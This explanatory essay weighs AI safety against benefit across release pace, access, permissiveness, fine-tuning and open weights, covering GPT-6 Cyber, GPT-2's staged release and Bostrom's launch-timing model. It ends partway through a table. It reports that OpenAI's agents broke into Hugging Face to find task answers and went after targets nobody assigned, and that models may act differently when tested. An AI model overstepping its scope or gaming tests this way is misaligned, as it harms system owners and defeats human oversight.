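# Preventing AI risks and unlocking AI benefits: the tradeoffs in pace, permitted uses, permissiveness and open weights

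## The decisions in which safety and benefit compete

General-purpose AI models write text and code, analyse data and carry out tasks across many subjects. To prevent harm, developers and governments hold back a model's release, admit only certain customers, or require the model to refuse certain requests. Each restriction can also delay or block useful work, and loosening it can allow some of the harm it was meant to prevent. Safety and benefit compete in six decisions: how fast to develop and release models, who gets access, which uses to allow, how readily models should comply with requests, whether customers may train them further, and whether to publish them for anyone to download.

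One product involves most of these decisions. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, announced a model that OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to find exploitable software flaws and to stay within the scope that researchers set. The company's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity, according to PCQuest's *From Firefox to Linux* (2026). On the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, the model reproduced 1,724 flaws and wrote working exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in) for 948 of them. Of those 948, 588 were new, and OpenAI sent the developers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes, as UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* relayed.

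Accounts differ on how many of these flaws have been fixed. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) says every flaw has been patched, while PCQuest says only that Mozilla has fixed many of the Firefox flaws and that the Linux maintainers have received proposed patches. Someone else with a similar tool could find and exploit any flaw that remains unpatched.

Ordinary scanners flag suspicious code, and a human then has to work out whether the weakness is real. A working exploit proves to the maintainer that it is, but also gives an attacker most of what an attack requires. A skill that serves both protection and attack is called a dual-use capability, and a developer cannot always leave it out. Anthropic, a rival US developer, did not train its model Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks. The model's ability to find flaws came from training in coding,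 reasoning and autonomous work, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported in April 2026.

### Six decisions and who loses

OpenAI faced the decision about pace weeks before the launch. In late September 2026 it paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months, after a series of incidents in which its AI agents had slipped out of control. The first pause followed a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI's agents had attacked to find the answers to a task. OpenAI resumed training in October with stronger protections and with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. A slower pace delays results for people who could use them, such as maintainers whose software has unrepaired flaws or patients waiting for a treatment that a model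 might have helped to find, but a faster pace harms the people affected by accidents.

Access decisions determine who may use a finished model. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers because attackers could use it to make cyberattacks much more powerful, Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. Those customers belong to Daybreak Red, a programme for authorised offensive testing. Tight limits hurt defenders who do not qualify. The Vanguard USA reported that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue, the programme's defensive tier, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who run downloadable models with the guardrails removed. Looser limits make it more likely that a customer will use the model to attack software, harming its owners and users. Whether tight or loose limits do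 more harm depends partly on who can get a comparable capability elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this comparison mathematically.

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model. Daybreak Red allows penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to try to break into its systems, but requires the client's permission. Banning this work would hurt the testers and the clients whose weak points they would have found, but without the permission requirement, people who never agreed to a test could be harmed. Permitted and prohibited uses are often harder to tell apart. Solaiman (2023) points out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that technical filters may fail to distinguish consensual sexual images from non-consensual ones. A provider that relies on such a filter either blocks lawful material or lets through fakes that harm the person shown.

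Permissiveness is how readily a model carries out a request that could serve either a harmful or a legitimate purpose. One of OpenAI's tests, RemoteExploitBench, measures whether a model can write working exploits for known flaws in programs such as GitLab and PostgreSQL, which are installed in a controlled environment. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra, the company's general flagship, refused all of them in its Daybreak Blue configuration, according to kv.by's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber*. A customer can therefore have access to a model that refuses to do this work. Strict settings hurt honest users through false refusals, in which the model refuses a legitimate request, while lenient settings hurt the targets of users who lied about their purpose.

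Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Customers use it to adapt a model to legal drafting, medical notes or a minority language, and they lose those versions if the provider forbids it. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards against harmful use, such as trained refusals and filters. If a provider allows fine-tuning without checks, the altered model can help someone harm other people.

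The last decision is whether to publish a model's weights, the learned numbers it runs on. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. Keeping them private shuts out users who cannot send confidential data to an outside company, as well as researchers and firms that cannot afford to build their own model. But once the weights are published, no provider can monitor the people using them or cut them off, which exposes others to harm from misuse.

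### Two errors

In each decision, a developer or legislator can err by blocking something useful or permitting something harmful. With the same tools, reducing one error usually increases the other.

Harm from releasing a model is easier to trace than harm from withholding it. A company generally finds out when attackers have broken in, and it may report the attack, and investigators may identify the tool the attackers used. But the maintainer of a small program who never had access to GPT-6 Cyber doesn't know which flaws it would have found. If someone later attacks through one of those flaws, hardly anyone will attribute the attack to the decision to withhold the model.

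There are exceptions on both sides. Security professionals know roughly what they are missing and tell reporters about it. Some victims of misuse never learn what caused the harm, and Solaiman warns that harm after deployment can be difficult to trace to a specific system. The successes of caution are also invisible, since nobody can point to the attack that a rejected applicant would have carried out. Visibility therefore does not always favour restriction. It probably does after a publicised disaster, but in quiet years a developer hears mainly from paying customers who want fewer refusals.

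Governments also face what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma" about when to act, because capabilities grow quickly and evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

### Marginal risk

Judging either error requires looking beyond the model itself. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. The 948 Linux exploits do not measure GPT-6 Cyber's marginal risk, because attackers could have produced some of them by other means. According to The Insider, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning a given flaw into a working attack, against 42.4% for Astra and 32.1% for the older GPT-5.6 Cyber. The new model therefore adds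 about six percentage points for someone who could already use Astra without refusals, but far more for someone whose requests Astra refuses. These scores measure skill on a test, and harm also requires someone to use the model against a real target.

NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, gave the idea a stricter form when it studied published weights under a presidential order of 2023. It counts a risk as marginal only if three conditions hold:

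- The risk is greater with widely available weights than with the same kind of model kept closed.
- It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
- It comes from future releases, over and above models whose weights are already out.

The same conditions apply to benefits. They are meant to avoid holding open models to a harsher standard than alternatives with a similar balance of benefit and risk. NTIA adds that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another, and it concedes that the test is hard to run. Researchers mostly study models after release, so the evidence for restricting a model may arrive only once it is already out.

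Another weakness of judging models by marginal risk is that small additions accumulate, as Bengio and colleagues stress. Suppose each new model raises expected yearly harm by 5% over its predecessor, and every developer correctly calls its own addition small. After ten releases, the harm has risen by 63%. Marginal risk is still the right way to judge a single release, but someone also has to track the total risk.

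### From hosted service to published weights

The table shows levels of access to a model, adapted from a list by Bengio and colleagues, and adds what a developer can still take back at each level. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's own software send requests to the model.

| Form of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | No outside access exists |
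| Hosted application | Send requests through a website or app | Block users, change safeguards, withdraw the model |
| API | Build the model into their own software | The same |
| API with fine-tuning | Train a customised version on the provider's service | The same, including the customised version |
| Open weights | Download, run, alter and pass on the model | Future official updates only; existing copies remain |
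| Fully open | Also study and reuse the training data and code | The same as for open weights |

The important difference is between the fourth row and the fifth, because a developer cannot undo the publication of a model's weights. A developer of a hosted model, which users reach only through the provider's service, can still publish the weights later if the model proves harmless. Once weights are published, hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can share it again. Developers can also choose a middle course, such as sending weights only to vetted researchers, though Solaiman considers such restrictions unreliable because recipients can pass the files on.

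Withdrawing a hosted model has limits too, because the developer can't take back an exploit that a customer has already received. Outsiders can also try to distil a model, which means training a copy on its answers. According to UA.News, OpenAI reported a rise in such attempts alongside the GPT-6 Cyber launch. Weights can also leak or be stolen, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

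A developer can lift a restriction on access at any time, which is a reason to start with the narrower form of access when the danger is uncertain. The developer still has to decide how long to keep the restriction, because people go without the model in the meantime and lifting the restriction later doesn't make up for the lost months.

### Moving along a tradeoff and improving both sides

Some changes reduce one error but increase the other, while some reduce both. Arguments about safety often confuse these two kinds of change. In an invented example, a provider receives 1,000 requests about software flaws, 900 from defenders and 100 from attackers, and a filter decides which to block.

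| Filter | Attackers' requests blocked (of 100) | Defenders' requests blocked (of 900) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original, loose setting | 60 | 45 |
| Original, strict setting | 90 | 270 |
| Improved | 92 | 40 |

Switching the original filter from loose to strict trades benefit for safety by blocking 30 more requests from attackers and 225 more from defenders. The switch is worthwhile only if letting through an attacker's request does, on average, more than 7.5 times as much damage as blocking a defender's. People who disagree about that ratio can reasonably choose different settings.

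The improved filter beats both old settings on both counts, so the ratio no longer affects the choice. Perhaps it checks who the customer is as well as what the request says. That check may have drawbacks the table leaves out, such as lost privacy or the exclusion of independent researchers who have no employer to vouch for them. The provider must also still choose how strict to make the new filter, which again means trading safety against benefit, though with better options than before.

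GPT-6 Cyber seems to include an improvement of this kind. The Insider reported that the model's ExploitGym score was about 16 points higher than its predecessor's, while the share of trials in which it strayed outside the permitted scope fell from about 5% to under 1%. Both results come from OpenAI's own tests, and the company worries that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Staying within the permitted scope also doesn't prevent harm when a customer deliberately sets a harmful one.

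### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI first tried to manage these decisions in public in 2019, with GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from the internet. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the benefits it expected, including writing assistants and better dialogue systems, translation and speech recognition. It also listed the misuses it feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and spam and phishing. The company therefore withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's 1.5 billion weights, and published a much smaller version. It admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and that some researchers could reproduce the work.

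OpenAI drew immediate criticism. EFF, a digital-rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but faulted the company for hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* argued for full publication.

OpenAI then carried out a staged release, in which a developer gives limited access first and widens it over time. It released increasingly large versions of the model, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between stages, it monitored online forums and shared the larger versions with outside researchers under legal agreements. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the nine months were meant to allow time to analyse risks and benefits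 and for other people to adapt.

The reasons for withholding the model weakened as others produced substitutes. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could.

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but it also said that researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company thought too low to rely on alone. In a Cornell University survey, respondents rated the credibility of the full model's writing at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version released in August. OpenAI cited the small size of that increase as a reason to publish the full model, so it was judging marginal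 risk against its own previous release.

Monitoring public forums would miss state-sponsored groups, which do not plan there. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible attackers into low-skilled individuals, moderately skilled programmers who might build a malicious product, and well-resourced groups such as state-sponsored actors. On the forums, they found talk of misuse, mostly from people with little technical understanding, but no sign of working code. The nine months without observed misuse could mean that GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing, that the delay helped, or that capable users kept out of sight. The first explanation has the most support, since producing convincing messages in bulk still took considerable human oversight. But nobody can compare 2019 with a year in which OpenAI published everything in February, so the episode is weak evidence for or against delay.

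Solaiman found that restricting language models became more common after GPT-2, especially among large companies with powerful systems. Staged release also proved unreliable. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before a planned release of the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later. OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, it reported then that even versions fine-tuned for harm stayed below its high-capability thresholds.

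In 2019 the stages of a release were different model sizes, but by 2026 they were different groups of customers. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview through a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get a model before the public does. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the aim as a head start for the organisations responsible for critical software, and Quartz (2026) reported that the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber to a few customers in its Daybreak Red tier and planned to extend it to the whole tier within weeks. On launch day it gave the rest of the tier GPT-5.6 Cyber, an older and weaker model.

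## The case for moving fast

When a developer holds back a cybersecurity model for a few weeks, the main harm is that software stays vulnerable for longer. Some advocates of speed think delay could do far more harm, because they expect future AI systems to cure most diseases and to slow or reverse ageing. Each year of delay would then leave millions of people to die of conditions that doctors could otherwise have treated.

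In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagined AI systems working like a "country of geniuses in a data center" and compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. The mathematician Olle Häggström recounts this in *Full speed ahead!*, an essay critical of both Amodei and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) describes regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys and killing every tumour cell without the side effects of chemotherapy. He also thinks advanced AI could help governments avoid wars, counter new bioweapons and make people much richer.

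OpenAI's models found software flaws in 2026, an early benefit but a modest one beside the longer lives that Bostrom thinks AI could bring. In November 2026 he said on a podcast that AI could raise life expectancy to between 1,200 and 1,400 years. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* noted that neither the interview nor his paper offers clinical evidence for such lifespans. Bostrom also doesn't expect quick medical gains from systems just short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. New treatments have to pass long trials and then take years to reach patients around the world. The largest benefits in the case for speed would therefore come from systems that nobody has built.

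### Surgery and Russian roulette

Bostrom founded Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and spent much of his career warning about human extinction, so his 2026 paper shocked Häggström and others who knew that work. The paper is about when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bostrom accepts that a launch could kill everyone, but he rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because a person can stay safe by not playing, whereas he thinks not launching superintelligence also carries risk.

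He compares humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but rising daily risk of death. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many more years in better health. Whether to operate, and when, depends on how much risk the patient will tolerate, how much they value years far in the future, and whether a better surgeon might become available.

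About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine changes radically. Bostrom argues that everyone will die if nobody builds advanced AI. He is replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on it and called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

This reply works only if the deaths of individuals are what matters, since people have always died and others have taken their place. Bostrom explicitly adopts that standard by taking a "person-affecting" perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist.

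### How Bostrom reaches 97%

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left to live, roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30).

He assumes that if the launch succeeds, new medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that constant risk, people would live an average of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400, more years.

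Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then gives the average person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years, and never launching gives 40. The two are equal when

*x* = 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97.

Launching therefore raises life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below about 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the break-even risk would rise to 98.6%.

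The high break-even risk depends mostly on the very long lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for example because ageing proved too hard to stop, the average person would have 60 years left and the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, because AI might also prevent accidents and infectious diseases. But someone who doubts that medicine can stop ageing has little reason to accept the 97% figure.

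Breaking even is also a weak standard. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, even though their life expectancy would be unchanged. A footnote in the paper allows the probability of catastrophe to stand for the share of humanity expected to die. One reader objected that the same calculation would then favour killing 97% of people to give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years.

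Bostrom answered that the model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is "acceptable". He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology proceed, and that the lottery would leave people with radically unequal lives even if their chances had been equal. His first point is correct, so it would be a mistake to cite 97% as a risk worth taking.

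### When waiting makes the launch safer

Bostrom next considers waiting while researchers reduce the danger. Suppose a launch today would carry a 50% risk of killing everyone, and that safety work cuts this risk by 5% a year. Waiting one year would lower it by 2.5 percentage points, to 47.5%.

In the model, one person in 40 (2.5%) dies during that year. Those people would have had only an even chance of surviving a launch, so the wait loses about half as much as it gains. Later years of waiting gain less, because less risk is left to remove, and lose more, because those who die would have had a better chance of surviving a launch. The gain and the loss are equal after about nine years, when the risk has fallen to 32%.

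The general formula for the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*)].

Here *p* is the risk of launching today and *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m₀* (1/40) and *m₁* (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is zero if safety work removes only 1% of the risk a year, because waiting reduces the risk too little. If it removes half the risk each year, four years are enough. The best delay is longest at rates between these two. However, if the risk is very high and there is almost no safety progress, the best choice is never to launch.

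Bostrom then changes how the model values future years. The table applies his formulas to a 50% starting risk that falls by 5% a year, adding one change at a time.

| Version of the model | Best delay | Risk of extinction at launch |
|---|---:|---:|
| All years of life count equally | 8.8 years | 32% |
| Each year counts 3% less than the one before | 15.3 years | 23% |
| Life after a successful launch is also twice as good | 5.7 years | 37% |
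| Extra years also matter less to someone who already has many | 9.1 years | 31% |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it shrinks the value of distant centuries, while the years people could lose soon keep nearly their full weight. Because each year of waiting is spent in worse conditions, a better life after the launch shortens the wait, but only up to a point. In the case shown, even an infinitely good life would not justify an immediate launch if the risk were above 52%, because the odds of reaching that life would rise faster through safety work than its value would fall through deaths and discounting.

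The last change takes into account that ten more years mean more to someone who would otherwise have 30 than to someone who would otherwise have 1,390. This makes people more reluctant to gamble the years they have. Bostrom measures that reluctance with a standard formula for risk aversion, using a typical value from studies in health economics.

In all four versions, launching on the best date still carries at least a 23% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom describes the best delays in most of his cases as modest, but the risk that remains after them can be very large.

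The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It spreads deaths evenly over time, so 2.5% of people die in the first year. In reality, 170,000 of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each day, or about 0.8% a year. The real rate is lower because most people are young or middle-aged and face their highest risk of death later. So a delay of a few years would mean about a third as many deaths as the model implies, which is a reason to wait longer than the table suggests.

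### Moving quickly, then pausing

In the model so far, developers could launch superintelligence today. In a more detailed version, Bostrom separates the years before AGI is ready to deploy from any deliberate pause afterwards. Safety researchers have only theory and weaker systems to work with until AGI is ready, but then they can study the real system under tight restrictions, look for ways it fails, and use its abilities to speed up their work.

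Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for perhaps weeks to months after the system first becomes available, followed by about a year of fast progress. He then expects several years at roughly the pace before the system was available. After that, he expects progress to become very slow because researchers will have solved the easier problems.

Under these assumptions, a month of waiting is most useful just after the system is ready, and the best pause at that stage often lasts between a few months and a few years. If the decision-maker can also speed up the earlier period, doing so is often worthwhile because that stage then comes sooner. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI, then being ready to slow down before deploying it fully.

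That advice depends heavily on the burst of safety progress, whose size and length Bostrom assumes. A finished system might be easier to study than its predecessors, but it might also be better at hiding its faults from testers. Holding back deployment also doesn't remove every danger, because a system can harm outsiders even when no customer has asked it to. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026 while trying to complete a task.

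Safety tests can improve on a fixed pause. In Bostrom's model of testing, nobody knows at first whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%, and the chance of failing equals the risk at the time. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would therefore pass four times out of five. Such tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

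Other events could change how long the best pause would be. Waiting would become more dangerous if systems close to AGI spread bioweapons or provoked wars, and safer if an effective anti-ageing treatment arrived. Bostrom says that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for AGI, since most of them would still be alive to see it.

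Some critics think Bostrom should have given more room to the possibility that death rates fall without AGI. He calculates what would happen in that case but never estimates how likely it is. If narrower AI tools or ordinary medical research could extend lives substantially, people would not have to rely on superintelligence to live longer. Bostrom agreed in the discussion that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but said it had been slow so far.

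### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom's models assume that one person can set the launch date. In practice, companies and governments compete, and someone would have to write and enforce the rules for a pause. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm.

If a pause came too early, people could conclude it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. A pause could also push development into secret projects or less careful countries. If it exempted national security, work could move from civilian companies to the military, with less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. Computer hardware and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, allowing a sudden and dangerous jump in capability when it ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent.

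The danger of a pause depends partly on who pauses. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading developer using its head start to take extra precautions, because this requires no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts any current lead at a few months at most, which leaves little time for safety work. A government moratorium could last longer, but it is more likely to stay in place after it is no longer needed. An international ban would need strict enforcement to stop work from moving elsewhere, and that enforcement might itself become oppressive. He thinks that if the United States and China were level, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking compliance.

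Bostrom calls these failures plausible without estimating how likely each one is, and he acknowledges that a failed campaign for a pause could still bring more money for safety research. His list is a good argument for designing a pause carefully and planning how it will end, but it doesn't show that pauses usually do more harm than good.

### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom's calculation gives no weight to the fact that extinction would also prevent every future generation from being born. Häggström found this startling because Bostrom's earlier work, including a 2003 argument about the far future, helped make future people a central concern of research on extinction. He also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to deflect criticism of the reckless conclusion, by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

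An interviewer for *Wired* raised the same problem, pointing out that no more people would be born after extinction. According to Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, Bostrom said that this had long concerned him but that the paper addressed what would be best for people alive now.

Bostrom defended his approach more fully in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it might form part of a more complicated view, and that philosophers can learn something by examining one part at a time. He also argued that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. A critic replied that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Another critic predicted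 that people would quote the paper loosely to support acceleration, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

Both sides have a point about how governments behave, but caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. Even a small concern for them changes the model's result considerably. In its basic version, with a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, launching after nine years gives people alive today an average of 774 more years of life. If they would give up a tenth of that for later generations, they could wait about 22 years, which would cut the risk of extinction from 32% to 16%.

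*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) had earlier reached a similar conclusion. It found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept more risk.

### Who benefits and who decides

The best launch date differs even among people alive today. Someone who is 80 or seriously ill may die during a delay that a healthy 20-year-old would easily survive, and someone living in poverty has less to lose from a gamble. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch. He rejects the opposing view that a person who has reached about 70 has already had a full life, which would favour the young and a longer wait. He argues that old age would be much less of a burden if medicine could restore people's health.

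These comparisons assume that everyone receives the new medicine. If only one person in ten did, and the rest still had 40 years left, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the break-even risk would still be 77%. Nine people in ten, however, would bear the risk without gaining any years of life. Bostrom sets aside the question of which countries and individuals would gain most, but the answer affects whether most people have any reason to accept the risk.

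Häggström's other main objection is that a few companies or governments could launch superintelligence without everyone else's consent, whereas a heart patient decides whether to have surgery. He admits that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that years of well-being capture what people want. He expects most people to find it absurd to trade a chance of living to 1,000 against a chance that AI kills everyone, although he cites no survey.

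In the discussion, Bostrom agreed that people have preferences his calculation leaves out. He said that parents who want their children to live may favour a later launch, while children who want their parents to live may favour an earlier one. On consent, he replied that analysing an operation can help a patient choose without taking the choice away. He also expects that the decision will probably be made through processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks it is useful to ask how different people might try to influence them. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't meet Häggström's demand, because people who would refuse the operation would undergo it anyway.

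## The case for slowing the most advanced AI

People who want to slow AI down usually accept that it could do a great deal of good, but they argue that most of this good will still be available after a delay. If a cancer drug arrives ten years late, patients who die in the meantime miss out, but everyone who falls ill afterwards can still take it. If AI kills everyone, the loss is permanent. The strength of this argument depends largely on whether people who do not exist yet count morally.

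### Years of delay and points of risk

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many possible lives are lost if humanity develops advanced technology late. Bostrom imagined a civilisation that settles the galaxies around our own. If each of their roughly 10 trillion stars could support 10 billion people, every second of delay would prevent more than 10 trillion possible lives.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that anyone who wants there to be as many good lives as possible should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of what the future could hold, while extinction loses all of it. By this reasoning, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is one percent of a billion. Bostrom used the term "astronomical waste"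 for the loss from delay, but writers who cite the paper now mostly use it for the loss from extinction, according to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*.

The answer changes if only people alive today matter. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of them, a loss Bostrom ranked alongside poverty, hunger and disease. Speed also matters, because they can benefit from much longer lives only if they survive until those become possible. Bostrom developed this argument in 2026.

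Taken alone, the 10-million-year figure would justify almost any delay for almost any gain in safety. But it leaves out the danger that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end civilisation before anyone builds safe superintelligence. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, includes this danger in an essay on "capability restraint". He puts it at 0.1% a year, compared with an individual's yearly risk of death of about 0.75%. He concludes that waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of waiting reduces the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

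In Bostrom's 2026 example, a 50% risk of extinction falls by a twentieth each year, and the best delay for people alive today is about nine years, which leaves a 32% risk. Carlsmith's figure can replace the individual death rate in that example if the aim is for civilisation to survive. The best delay is then about 64 years, which leaves a risk of about 2%, assuming a safe launch would end the other dangers. The 64-year figure is not a sound basis for planning, because safety researchers would probably run out of easy problems long before then. But people who agree on every fact about AI could still disagree by decades about when to launch it if their aims differ.

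Carlsmith thinks a well-coordinated world would wait several years, perhaps longer. He criticises advocates of restraint who think it is worthwhile even when the risk is 1% or less, or who want something like a formal proof of safety before development resumes. Other dangers continue during the wait, so at some point waiting another year reduces overall safety.

### What the extra time is for

Carlsmith argues that developers need enough time at each stage to learn how to make the next stage safe. This remains true even if AI systems do most of the safety research, because they need time to do it.

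Dario Amodei thinks the time gained by slowing down would be more useful now than in 2023, when he saw little sense in calls for a pause. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or attack a computer network. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares safety research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can study the problem directly. Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers spend it on safety.

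A total ban could waste the extra time it creates by stopping safety researchers from working on real systems. Carlsmith therefore prefers a series of checkpoints to a single long pause. Before each potentially dangerous step, a developer would have to show a neutral regulator that the step was safe, much as aircraft makers and nuclear operators do. One risk of this approach is that research meant to make a model safe can also teach people how to build a stronger one.

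A leading developer can also slow down alone by using its head start for safety work. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead", and it is the kind of pause Bostrom is most comfortable with. Once the lead is gone, the company must either speed up again or drop out of the race and leave the other companies to take the same risks.

### Three proposals

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. Signers included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They argued that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such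 tools. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but did not call for a slowdown.

Amodei went further on 12 September and called for a slower pace now. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and in the Hugging Face attack a group of OpenAI's agents had gone after targets that nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

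1. Each leading developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This would require government help, including an exemption from competition law.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

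The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement within the third step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues against a full pause now, calling stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely.

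The second essay adds a more specific proposal, that companies be required to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly better model before using it to improve later models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which he expects would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company continued it. These are median results from a very uncertain model, and Lifland favours a much longer slowdown. By these estimates, the waiting period alone would add much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

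The global ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a draft treaty led by the United States and China. Countries would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. The treaty would last until researchers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

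| Proposal | What it would stop | What it would leave running |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Nothing by itself | All development and use |
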